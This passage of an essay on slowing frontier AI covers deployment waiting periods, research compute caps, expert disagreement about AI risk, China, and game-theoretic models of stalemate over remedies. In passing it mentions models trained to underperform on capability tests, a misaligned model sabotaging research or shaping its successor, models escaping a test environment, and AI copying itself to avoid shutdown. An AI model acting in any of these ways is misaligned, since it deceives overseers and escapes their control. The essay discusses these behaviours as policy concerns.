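These objections are strong if safety cases are the only means of slowing AI research, but weaker if a regulator uses safety cases alongside a general slowdown. Westover agrees that risk assessment should help determine the pace.

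### A waiting period before new models help with research

Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Researchers could still use older models during that time. An earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project would let companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

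The waiting period would slow progress very little if AI contributes little to research, and most if AI is rapidly improving itself. People who doubt that AI will improve itself this quickly may therefore be willing to accept the wait. The wait would also delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or shape its successor. If a company could still sell a new model during this period, the public would see what the model could do before the company's own researchers used it.

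annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how this might work. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which would start the clock. Until the wait ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could go on training it. The required wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release a particular version early to deal with a specific incident.

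A company could secretly run the new model on chips the auditor didn't know about. It could also sell the model to an outside firm that would do the research and return the results, or use a rival's newer model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors would therefore need to account for all of a company's compute, much as they would under a cap. Companies might also claim that a new model was only a small improvement. In annawang's version of the rule, the wait would apply once any version of a model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

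The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures for the waiting periods are medians, and Lifland says those for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months for the full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
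| Wait of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development | About 2 weeks for AI research and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Cap of 15% on research compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

Lifland says it is generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to significantly more capable models, so it would probably gain less time. The cap seems to gain much more time than either wait, but the estimates use different milestones and come from a group that slightly prefers caps.

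That preference is mild. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), the best policy would combine the cap and the wait, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has larger effects later. They would support either one if it proved much easier to pass than the other. Anthropic's Hubinger would rather block companies from using risky models internally than limit their research compute.

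### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

The main technical objection to any fixed limit on compute is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers would need only a tenth of the computation after about two years, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold ability constant. The rate may now be higher, because the estimate predates the acceleration of summer 2026, which Amodei attributes mainly to AI helping to build AI.

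Limiting research compute partly answers this objection, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because the company probably also gave its researchers much more compute.

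Suppose a cap reduced research compute from 64% of a company's total to 15%. By Tadepalli's formula, software would then improve about half as fast with the same labour, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would take about four years instead of two. The slowdown could be greater, because AI models that do research also run on the restricted chips. But if better models made the remaining labour 3.3 times as productive, software would improve as fast as before.

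Limiting only training runs would let researchers keep improving their algorithms, which could create the overhang that opponents of a pause fear. Lifland adds that China might steal the unused algorithms in the meantime.

Regulators could respond by adjusting the limits as models improve. The AI Futures Project recommends regularly testing each company's internal models and tightening the limits if the models' abilities grow too fast. A company might then train its models to do badly on the tests. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and having AI check the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

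## What the supporters of rival remedies disagree about

Two people who call AI dangerous and have identical values can still disagree about a pause because one expects a 5% chance of disaster and the other 90%. Scott Alexander's guesses about a world without AI imply that a ten-year pause carries about a 7% chance of disaster from other causes. On those guesses, someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% should reject the pause even if it would make AI perfectly safe, while someone who puts it at 90% should accept the pause even if it would only cut that risk to 89%.

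If most disputes about remedies are like this one, people agree less about the danger than they seem to, and better evidence about the danger would settle much of the disagreement. Several studies help test this, although none had safety researchers choose between the remedies.

### How far people agree about the danger

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those who received the questionnaire. Most were academics, and only about ten worked on AI safety. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. An expert can evidently be concerned about catastrophe without thinking the danger large enough to justify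 a burdensome remedy.

Field found two broad outlooks among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool, while others expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own. These outlooks correlated with views on when to build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, respondents who wanted AGI soon gave it 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it gave it 1.8. Wanting to delay AGI is close to wanting a pause, so this is some evidence that people's views on remedies follow their views on the hazard.

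Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read this research, and when Field had respondents read a short passage about AI risk, their opinions barely changed.

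A much longer exchange of arguments did not change people's minds much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate in spring 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

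One sceptic in the exercise thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This can't be right for every policy, since a 25% risk may justify sacrifices that a 1% risk does not. But it is right for policies that require little sacrifice. People who disagree enormously about the danger can still agree on incident reports or independent tests, though they will disagree about a ban lasting decades.

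In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers and company heads talk at length, and to label each premise by type. They then paired optimists with pessimists about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions. In each pair they looked for root disagreements, those that do not merely follow from another.

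| Type of claim | Example of a disputed question | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could many well-behaved AIs contain the damage from a bad one? | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters nobody can undo? | 38.6% | 19.0% |
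| Value | Which outcomes are desirable? | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. The examples of disputes about causes, forecasts and facts come from a comparison of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects gradual progress, with time to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and leave people no second chance.

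Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make disputes about values look rarer than they are. Koçak and colleagues tried to correct for this by having the models infer missing premises, and they point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants also disagreed mainly about predictions. A more serious limit is that the study pairs people who fear AI with people who don't, so it explains disagreement about the danger much better than disagreement among people who fear AI but favour different remedies.

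*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them accepted to some extent that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, some named its support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had fed a race, and others named its campaign for a pause, which they thought unhelpful. Four worried about careless companies developing closed models, while one was more worried about the misuse of open ones. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, so the full range of opinion was probably wider.

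Disagreement about how dangerous AI is therefore explains much of the conflict over remedies, especially between people who want to stop AI development and people who want to continue it. It explains less of the conflict among those who already expect a serious chance of catastrophe. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, what China would do, who should hold power over AI and how soon it will become dangerous.

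### How hard alignment is and how long it needs

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing AI by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. Scher and colleagues think alignment may take decades, far more time than an American slowdown could gain. Much of the argument between supporters of pacing and supporters of a treaty is about how much time alignment needs, and nobody knows how to measure that.

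Experience with current models has not settled the matter. A participant in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* lists several points on which informed people remain unconvinced by the pessimists. One is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Pessimists expect this to become harder as systems grow more capable. Their opponents reply that models such as Claude already seem to understand the idea fairly well, and that developers could stop before corrigibility breaks down. The participant has taken some of these people through the pessimists' whole argument, and they still rejected a few of the steps.

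Experiments could help by testing whether methods that keep one generation of models honest also work on the next. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants which events before 2030 would most change their minds. The worried group mostly chose results in alignment research, while the sceptics mostly chose demonstrations of AI seeking power or the development of lethal technologies. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

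The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, which is close to the kind of demonstration they had in mind. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people its questions again.

Good results are less likely to persuade the pessimists, because they expect the worst failures to appear only in much more capable systems. Both sides could partly solve this by saying in advance what evidence would be enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that companies' safety policies contain necessary conditions for releasing a model, and suggests turning these into sufficient conditions that a treaty could set for resuming development. Someone who expects alignment to take two years and someone who expects it to take thirty could then sign the same agreement, and its length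 would depend on the results.

Supporters of rival remedies may at least agree on which experiments to run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records a high level of agreement on research priorities among contributors from around the world. No comparable agreement exists on policy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks they believe in and which methods they think are most promising for each, but predicts that their answers will contradict each other and show no clear majority.

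### Whether China would keep an agreement

The Chinese government reacted badly to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its title with the employees' warning, reports that Beijing called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay had given Beijing something to object to by also warning that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

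This was a rejection of the American companies' motives, and it leaves open how China would answer a formal offer of equal limits. The United States made no such offer, and President Trump refused to slow down at all because he wanted to keep the American lead, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If both countries use the incident hotline that the White House began to set up that month, each will learn whether the other reports its accidents promptly and truthfully. That would be better evidence about a future treaty than anything either government says about the other's intentions.

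People who expect China to cooperate argue that doing so would be in its own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could come to favour a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons, and that fear of losing control of AI already influences what governments do. A government that expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control would see nothing to gain from building it first. On this view, whether China would keep an agreement depends partly on whether its leaders believe the danger is real.

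American policy may also influence whether China races. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark attacked Amodei's idea that a coalition of democracies should build a commanding lead. He argued that if the West tries this, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both will neglect safety in order to win. American policymakers who assume that China will race can thus help cause the race, but if they wrongly assume that it will cooperate, they may lose the lead and get nothing in return.

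Trusting the wrong partner could have severe consequences. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that the overhang from a managed slowdown might let a single secret project reach superintelligence within a week. Plan A's designers want to guard against this by making progress reversible. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. The countries could also build new data centres on neutral ground, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. These measures would reduce the need for trust, but they wouldn't apply to chips that inspectors hadn't found.

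Supporters of rival remedies disagree much less about the size of the American lead, which the AI Futures Project and Amodei both put at about a year or less. Comparing both countries' models on the same tests can narrow the range further, although secret models will always leave some doubt. A supporter of pacing and a supporter of a treaty could agree that the lead is eight months and disagree only about what researchers could achieve in that time.

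Trial inspections at a few data centres in each country would also show whether the technical methods work and whether the two governments can tolerate each other's inspectors. They would not show what either country does at sites it has not declared.

Even with perfect information about China, people would still disagree about values. Suppose that a unilateral slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but raise the chance that China ends up dominating AI from 10% to 30%. The slowdown would then be worthwhile only to someone who considers Chinese dominance less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. People who fear permanent dictatorship almost as much as extinction would reject it.

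### Who should hold the power

Two people with identical forecasts can choose different remedies because they fear different abuses of power over AI. A treaty gives that power to governments, licensing gives it to a regulator, and relying on safety-focused companies leaves it with their managers. Open weights give some of it to anyone who can afford the chips needed to run the models.

Solving alignment would not end this dispute. One commenter on Tegmark's post opposed the race because the winner, or the winner's AI, would gain total power over humanity. An AI that obeyed its owner would make that outcome more likely. Supporters of open weights similarly fear a few companies controlling closed models.

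The 2025 superintelligence statement provoked an argument about who should decide whether to lift its proposed ban, because it required public support as well as scientific consensus. One commenter would happily have signed if it had required only scientific consensus. After decades in California, where voters decide many questions directly, this person did not trust the public with a critical decision. They argued that elites had protected valuable but unpopular things such as free speech and free markets.

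The public seems less divided than the experts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between designs for regulating AI. Respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Their preference for safety was strong whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or war, but their preference for international rules was modest except for military AI. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made much difference to support for regulation.

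These answers are a problem for anyone who wants to leave AI to responsible companies, and somewhat encouraging for supporters of a treaty. But legislators can't infer from a general preference for government whether voters would accept an agency that could switch off a model they rely on, or whether they would pay higher prices for slower progress.

The dispute can still narrow as people see whether a regulator uses its powers fairly, whether companies keep their promises and how much harm open models do. So far each side has reasons for distrust, including the unexplained recall of June 2026 and Anthropic's abandoned promise to stop. A regulator that explained its decisions and sometimes lost appeals against them would probably win over some opponents of licensing.

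How much risk of tyranny to accept in return for a lower risk of extinction is a question of values. Such questions probably matter more in the debate about remedies than in the podcast arguments, where they accounted for 11% of root disagreements. Almost everyone in those arguments could agree that extinction is bad, but they would find it much harder to agree on who should control the world's most powerful technology if humanity survives.

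### How soon the dangerous stage will come

The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics saw a 90% chance, and its worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They were much closer on the risk over the next thousand years. The worried group saw a 40% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance.

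If the danger is four centuries away, there is little need for a treaty now. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. These answers now look doubtful, since by November 2026 Amodei thought AI might soon build its own successors. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 check on an earlier exercise by the same institute. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve, and the AI experts had underestimated progress too. That is a reason to expect the dangerous stage sooner than the sceptics do, though forecasters who misjudged benchmark results could still be right about extinction.

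People who expect the dangerous stage soon disagree mainly about how quickly it will unfold. Of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, four thought progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that the world would go from looking fairly normal to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

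The choice of remedy depends heavily on how fast the transition is. With a month's warning, a regulator who waits for a model to fail a test has no time to write new rules or negotiate with China, so any limits have to be in force already. With two years, licensing and conditional pauses have a reasonable chance of working, and people can correct an early mistake. Someone who expects a slow transition may also prefer to wait, because governments will later have better models to study and clearer evidence of danger.

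Evidence can do the most to answer this question, because AI companies already have much of what is needed. METR's and Tadepalli's estimates of how much AI contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration are far apart. Evaluators with access to the company's records of staff, computing and experiments could probably narrow that gap within months. The rest will become clear with time, but if the pessimists are right, by then it will be too late to choose a slower remedy.

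### Two camps, or a first choice and a fallback

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark divides the field into two camps by whether they want to race to superintelligence. He reports that Camp A, which wants to build it first, considers it inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, while Camp B, which opposes a race, fears extinction, lost control or tyranny. He wanted the public to see the difference because most people he met, including senior decision-makers, assumed that everyone was simply for or against AI.

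Tegmark also wrote in October 2025 that Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wanted binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei, who still leads a company trying to stay at the frontier, has since proposed that the government license frontier models. We can no longer reliably infer from someone's camp whether they want binding rules.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* replaces the camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to get an international agreement that stops the race, so that people can build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. The author, who is pessimistic about alignment, thinks many people would rank the plans the same way but work on different ones because they disagree about what is achievable. Someone who expects the race to end in disaster will work on Plan 1 even if an agreement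 is unlikely, while someone who thinks a little safety effort will probably be enough will work on Plan 2.

This describes some people better than Tegmark's camps do. One commenter on his post used to want to build superintelligence before somebody evil did, but changed sides after realising how hard alignment would be. That person now supports a halt but expects it to fail, so also looks for ways to make Camp A's attempt survivable. Feasibility also seems to be part of the obstacle for the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was possible.

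But not everyone has the same first choice. Belrose and Amodei, for example, oppose a pause on its merits. Some people also fear that a deal with China would leave a dictatorship in permanent control of part of the future. The reply's author asks anyone who would be sorry to see Plan 1 succeed to explain why. A survey could ask experts which plan they would choose if every country were certain to comply. The answers would separate experts who reject a halt itself from those who only doubt that the world could carry it out.

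The two plans can also interfere with each other even when people agree on how to rank them. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that every expert who works only on Plan 2 signals to the public that the risk is manageable. Opponents of a halt can then ask why so many safety researchers are doing technical work if they expect a catastrophe. Another commenter pointed out that someone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to speed up. A researcher can avoid the first problem by publicly supporting a halt while working on alignment. The second problem is harder for a company to avoid, because staying at the frontier as a fallback helps advance it.

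## How disagreement over remedies can delay action

People who all recognise a danger may still do nothing about it because they doubt that others will join in, because they gain by leaving the sacrifice to someone else, or because they want different remedies. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple two-player game for each of these problems, and a solution to one may not help with another.

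In the tables below, Side 1 chooses a row and Side 2 chooses a column at the same time. The first number in each cell is Side 1's payoff and the second is Side 2's.

### Three games

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone.

| | Side 2 acts | Side 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
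| **Side 1 waits** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If acting together is worth 3 to each side, acting alone is worth nothing, and waiting is worth 2, both sides do best when both act. But if the chance that the other side will act is p, acting is worth 3p on average, so a side should act only if p is above two thirds. Two sides that doubt each other will therefore both wait, even though both would prefer to act together. Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument describes the same problem, which can be solved by assuring each side that the other will act. Nobody has to enforce the result, because neither side gains by waiting once the other acts.

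In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help.

| | Side 2 slows down | Side 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Side 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But a side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Each side therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, even if they agree completely about the danger and the remedy. To slow down together, they need inspections and penalties, or a long relationship in which a side that cheats today loses the other's cooperation later.

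In the game called the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Suppose Side 1 prefers a pause, Side 2 prefers licensing, and neither remedy can happen unless both sides support it.

| | Side 2 backs a pause | Side 2 backs licensing |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 backs a pause** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Side 1 backs licensing** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each side would rather have the other's remedy than none, but they have difficulty choosing between the two. Once they settle on one, neither gains by abandoning it, so they don't need inspectors.

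The game has two obvious equilibria, one for each remedy. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own strategy. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random. Side 1 backs the pause with probability 3/5, and Side 2 backs it with probability 2/5. Side 1 then expects 1.2 from either choice (3 × 2/5 for the pause and 2 × 3/5 for licensing), so it has no reason to change, and the same is true of Side 2. Both back the pause with probability 6/25 and both back licensing with probability 6/25, so they back different remedies 52% of the time, even though both know everything about the game. Each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both backed the other side's preferred remedy.

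More warnings about the danger would not help these two, but talking to each other might. If they agreed to let a coin toss decide, they would always make the same choice, and each would get an average payoff of 2.5. However, talking also lets each side announce that it will never change its mind. If both do so, the outcome depends on who can wait longer.

### Reforms that everyone wants and nobody wants to pay for

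Governments sometimes let debt and inflation grow for years, although everyone can see that the policy has to end. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain this as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side endures the harm from delay while waiting for the other to give way. The idea comes from biology, where it describes two animals fighting over a prize.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Alesina and Drazen (1989) give examples from Europe after the First World War. Politicians in France, Germany and Italy agreed that they had to reduce large budget deficits, but right-wing parties wanted proportional income taxes and taxes on goods, while left-wing parties wanted capital levies and more progressive income taxes. In France and Italy the deadlock ended when the right consolidated its power, and the working class bore most of the burden.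 Britain also had to repair its finances but did so quickly, because the Conservatives were strong enough to impose their solution.

The reforms that finally worked had often been tried or proposed before. Raymond Poincaré's successful French programme of 1926 resembled the one he had tried in 1924. Israel's government had earlier rejected many parts of its July 1985 plan. If these cases are typical, a stalemate can end because one side gets tired of waiting, without anyone finding a better remedy. But Alesina and Drazen chose these cases to motivate their model, and they accept that no single model explains every delay.

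In the model, the government covers part of its deficit in ways that harm everyone, such as printing money. Each of two groups knows how much this hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other. The group that concedes pays more than half of the new taxes. Each group keeps comparing what it would lose by waiting a little longer with the expected gain, which is the chance that the other group will concede in that time multiplied by the tax it would save. At first, each hopes that the other is suffering badly and will soon give up. As time passes without a concession, each learns that the other is suffering less than it had hoped, until one decides that waiting is no longer worthwhile.

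The group that suffers most concedes first. If everyone knew which group that was, it would concede immediately, so delay depends on the groups not knowing. Delay also disappears if the groups would share the taxes equally, and it grows as the shares become more unequal. Measures that make inflation easier to live with, such as linking wages to prices, postpone reform if nothing else changes.

By the same logic, the people most frightened of an AI catastrophe would be the first to accept a remedy they dislike. A side could therefore gain by hiding how much it fears delay, or by exaggerating how bad its rival's remedy is. Outsiders who hear only the public statements might conclude that the two sides disagree about the danger, when they disagree only about the remedy.

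### A simple version with a disaster

Delaying action on AI may do little harm for years and then end in catastrophe. The following model illustrates that case. It is much simpler than Alesina and Drazen's, and its numbers are invented.

Two sides favour different remedies, and they adopt neither until one side concedes. Meanwhile, disaster strikes at rate λ, so its probability in a short time dt is λdt. If it strikes, each side loses D. The side that concedes gets L, and the other side gets a larger amount, W.

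Suppose that a side waits for a short time dt before conceding. If the other side concedes at rate h, there is a probability h dt that it does so first, and the side that waited gains W − L. There is also a probability λdt that disaster strikes, in which case the side that waited gets −D instead of L and so loses L + D. A side is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

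h(W − L) = λ(L + D), so **h = λ(L + D)/(W − L)**.

In the mixed equilibrium each side concedes at this rate. Concessions therefore arrive at a combined rate of 2h, while disaster arrives at rate λ. The chance that disaster comes first is λ/(λ + 2h), which simplifies to

**1/(1 + 2(L + D)/(W − L))**.

The table uses W = 10 and D = 90. A side might value conceding at L because it thinks its own remedy would work but the other side's might fail and lead to the same disaster. For example, if it sees a 70% chance of that failure, L = 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 90 = −60.

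| Value of conceding, L | Chance of failure that each side sees in the other's remedy | Chance that disaster comes before a concession | Average wait for either, if λ is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 2% | 1 year |
| −20 | 30% | 18% | 9 years |
| −60 | 70% | 54% | 27 years |

The two sides nearly always settle in time when both see the remedies as almost equally good. If each thinks the other's remedy is nearly as bad as disaster, disaster is more likely than not to come before they settle, even though both would still rather concede than suffer it.

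The rate λ cancels out of the final formula. If disaster becomes five times as likely each year, both sides concede five times as fast, so the chance that disaster comes first stays the same. A warning that the danger is closer would therefore make the two sides concede sooner without lowering that chance. With λ at 10% a year, the average wait falls to about two and a half months when L is 6 and about five years when L is −60, but the chances of disaster remain 2% and 54%.

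Warning that the disaster would be worse might improve the odds of acting before it happens, depending on why each side dislikes the other's remedy. If L is −60 because the remedy would be expensive or give power to the wrong people, doubling D to 180 makes conceding look better by comparison, and the chance that disaster comes first falls from 54% to 23%. But if L is −60 because each side expects the other's remedy to fail, doubling D also makes that failure worse. The chance then stays at 54%, because it depends only on how likely each side thinks the other's remedy is to fail.

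Waiting also gains neither side anything on average. With L at −60, each side wins 23% of the time, concedes 23% of the time and suffers the disaster 54% of the time. Its average payoff is −60, the same as if it had conceded at once. Tossing a coin to choose the remedy would give each side an average of −25.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

- There are only two sides, they have the same payoffs, and they know each other's payoffs.
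- They cannot compromise between the remedies.
- The danger per year is constant, and both sides estimate it correctly.
- Delay costs nothing apart from the risk of disaster, and payoffs next year count as much as payoffs today.
- One concession is enough to put a remedy into effect, and everyone then keeps to it.
- Each side chooses at random when to concede. The same game has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately because it is sure the other never will.

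If delay were profitable, for example, λ would no longer cancel. Suppose each side earned b a year while nothing changed, as frontier companies may while nobody restricts them. To keep each side indifferent between waiting and conceding, its rival would have to concede at the slower rate h = (λ(L + D) − b)/(W − L). With L at 6, λ at 2% a year and b at 1, the chance that disaster comes first doubles to about 4%. If b were above 1.92, neither side would have a reason to concede, and the stalemate would continue because of the money even though the two sides hardly disagreed about the remedy.

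### Choosing an agreement and keeping it

Governments face a similar choice when they negotiate with each other. Many possible treaties may be better for all of them than no treaty, but each government prefers a different one. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) argues that this was the main difficulty in global communications, including broadcasting, satellites and the division of the radio spectrum. The governments disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. Krasner attributes the different outcomes to the parties' interests and relative power.

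The battle of the sexes describes this problem better than the prisoner's dilemma, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thinks choosing between the two is a mistake, because governments usually have to bargain over which agreement to make and then prevent each other from breaking it. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition over two possible deals, and the enforcement that follows as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the states keep or break the deal they chose.

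The two stages affect each other. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the distant future, because a state that cheats now will lose the later benefits. Fearon agrees that caring about the future helps states keep an agreement, but argues that it also gives them a reason to bargain harder, because whoever wins better terms will enjoy them for longer.

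In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, measured against having no deal. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, they have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. The same formula gives an average delay of five years at a discount rate of 2%. Governments might therefore agree sooner on temporary limits for AI than on a treaty meant to last for generations, but they would also have less reason to keep a temporary deal as it neared its end.

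Fearon finds similar reasoning in the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles was willing to bear the cost of an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give way first. The example fits the model, but Fearon offers it only as a preliminary test and admits it is hard to measure how much different governments care about the future.

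Fearon also warns against judging the importance of bargaining from negotiations alone. Governments that expect each other to cheat will not bargain seriously. They may sign a vague declaration, discuss how to monitor an agreement, or not talk at all. Serious negotiations therefore tend to happen where governments think they can enforce the result, which helps explain why those negotiations get stuck on terms. To find out what is blocking limits on AI, we have to look at the agreements nobody has tried to negotiate as well as those in dispute.

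### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

All these models assume that people judge the danger before they compare the remedies. Some people may instead doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedies. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three about the environment and one about crime.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, followed by a proposed remedy. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans expected a rise at least that large when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The remedy made no difference to the Democrats' answers.

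Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. In the crime experiment, participants read about violent break-ins along with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposal was for looser laws. Campbell said that a remedy can be more immediately threatening than the problem.

The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, too few to give a precise estimate of the effect. Later work supports the general idea. In *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment with 438 Americans, conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the researchers drew attention to government regulations. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) found in four experiments that linking an issue to a liberal or conservative remedy could make people more divided over the issue itself,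 partly because they believed that one party's gain must be the other's loss.

But outside the laboratory, a change of message would probably produce a much smaller gap than 33 percentage points. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 points, and the effects differed little between the parties. The megastudy doesn't refute the earlier experiment, because it measured attitudes to the environment rather than belief in a temperature forecast.

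Campbell and Kay did not study AI, but if people react to AI in the same way, someone who hates the idea of a world treaty may come to think the danger is small. Solution aversion could explain part of the correlation Field found between worry about losing control of AI and wanting to delay AGI.

Underestimating the danger would also make a war of attrition more dangerous. Suppose both sides in the illustration believe that λ is half its true value. They concede half as fast, but disaster still arrives at the true rate. The chance that disaster comes before a concession rises from 2% to 4% when L is 6, and from 54% to 70% when L is −60. Correcting the mistake would lower that chance, even though the chance doesn't depend on λ when both sides estimate it correctly. An advocate who presents the danger together with one divisive remedy may make the mistake harder to correct.

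### Ways out of a stalemate

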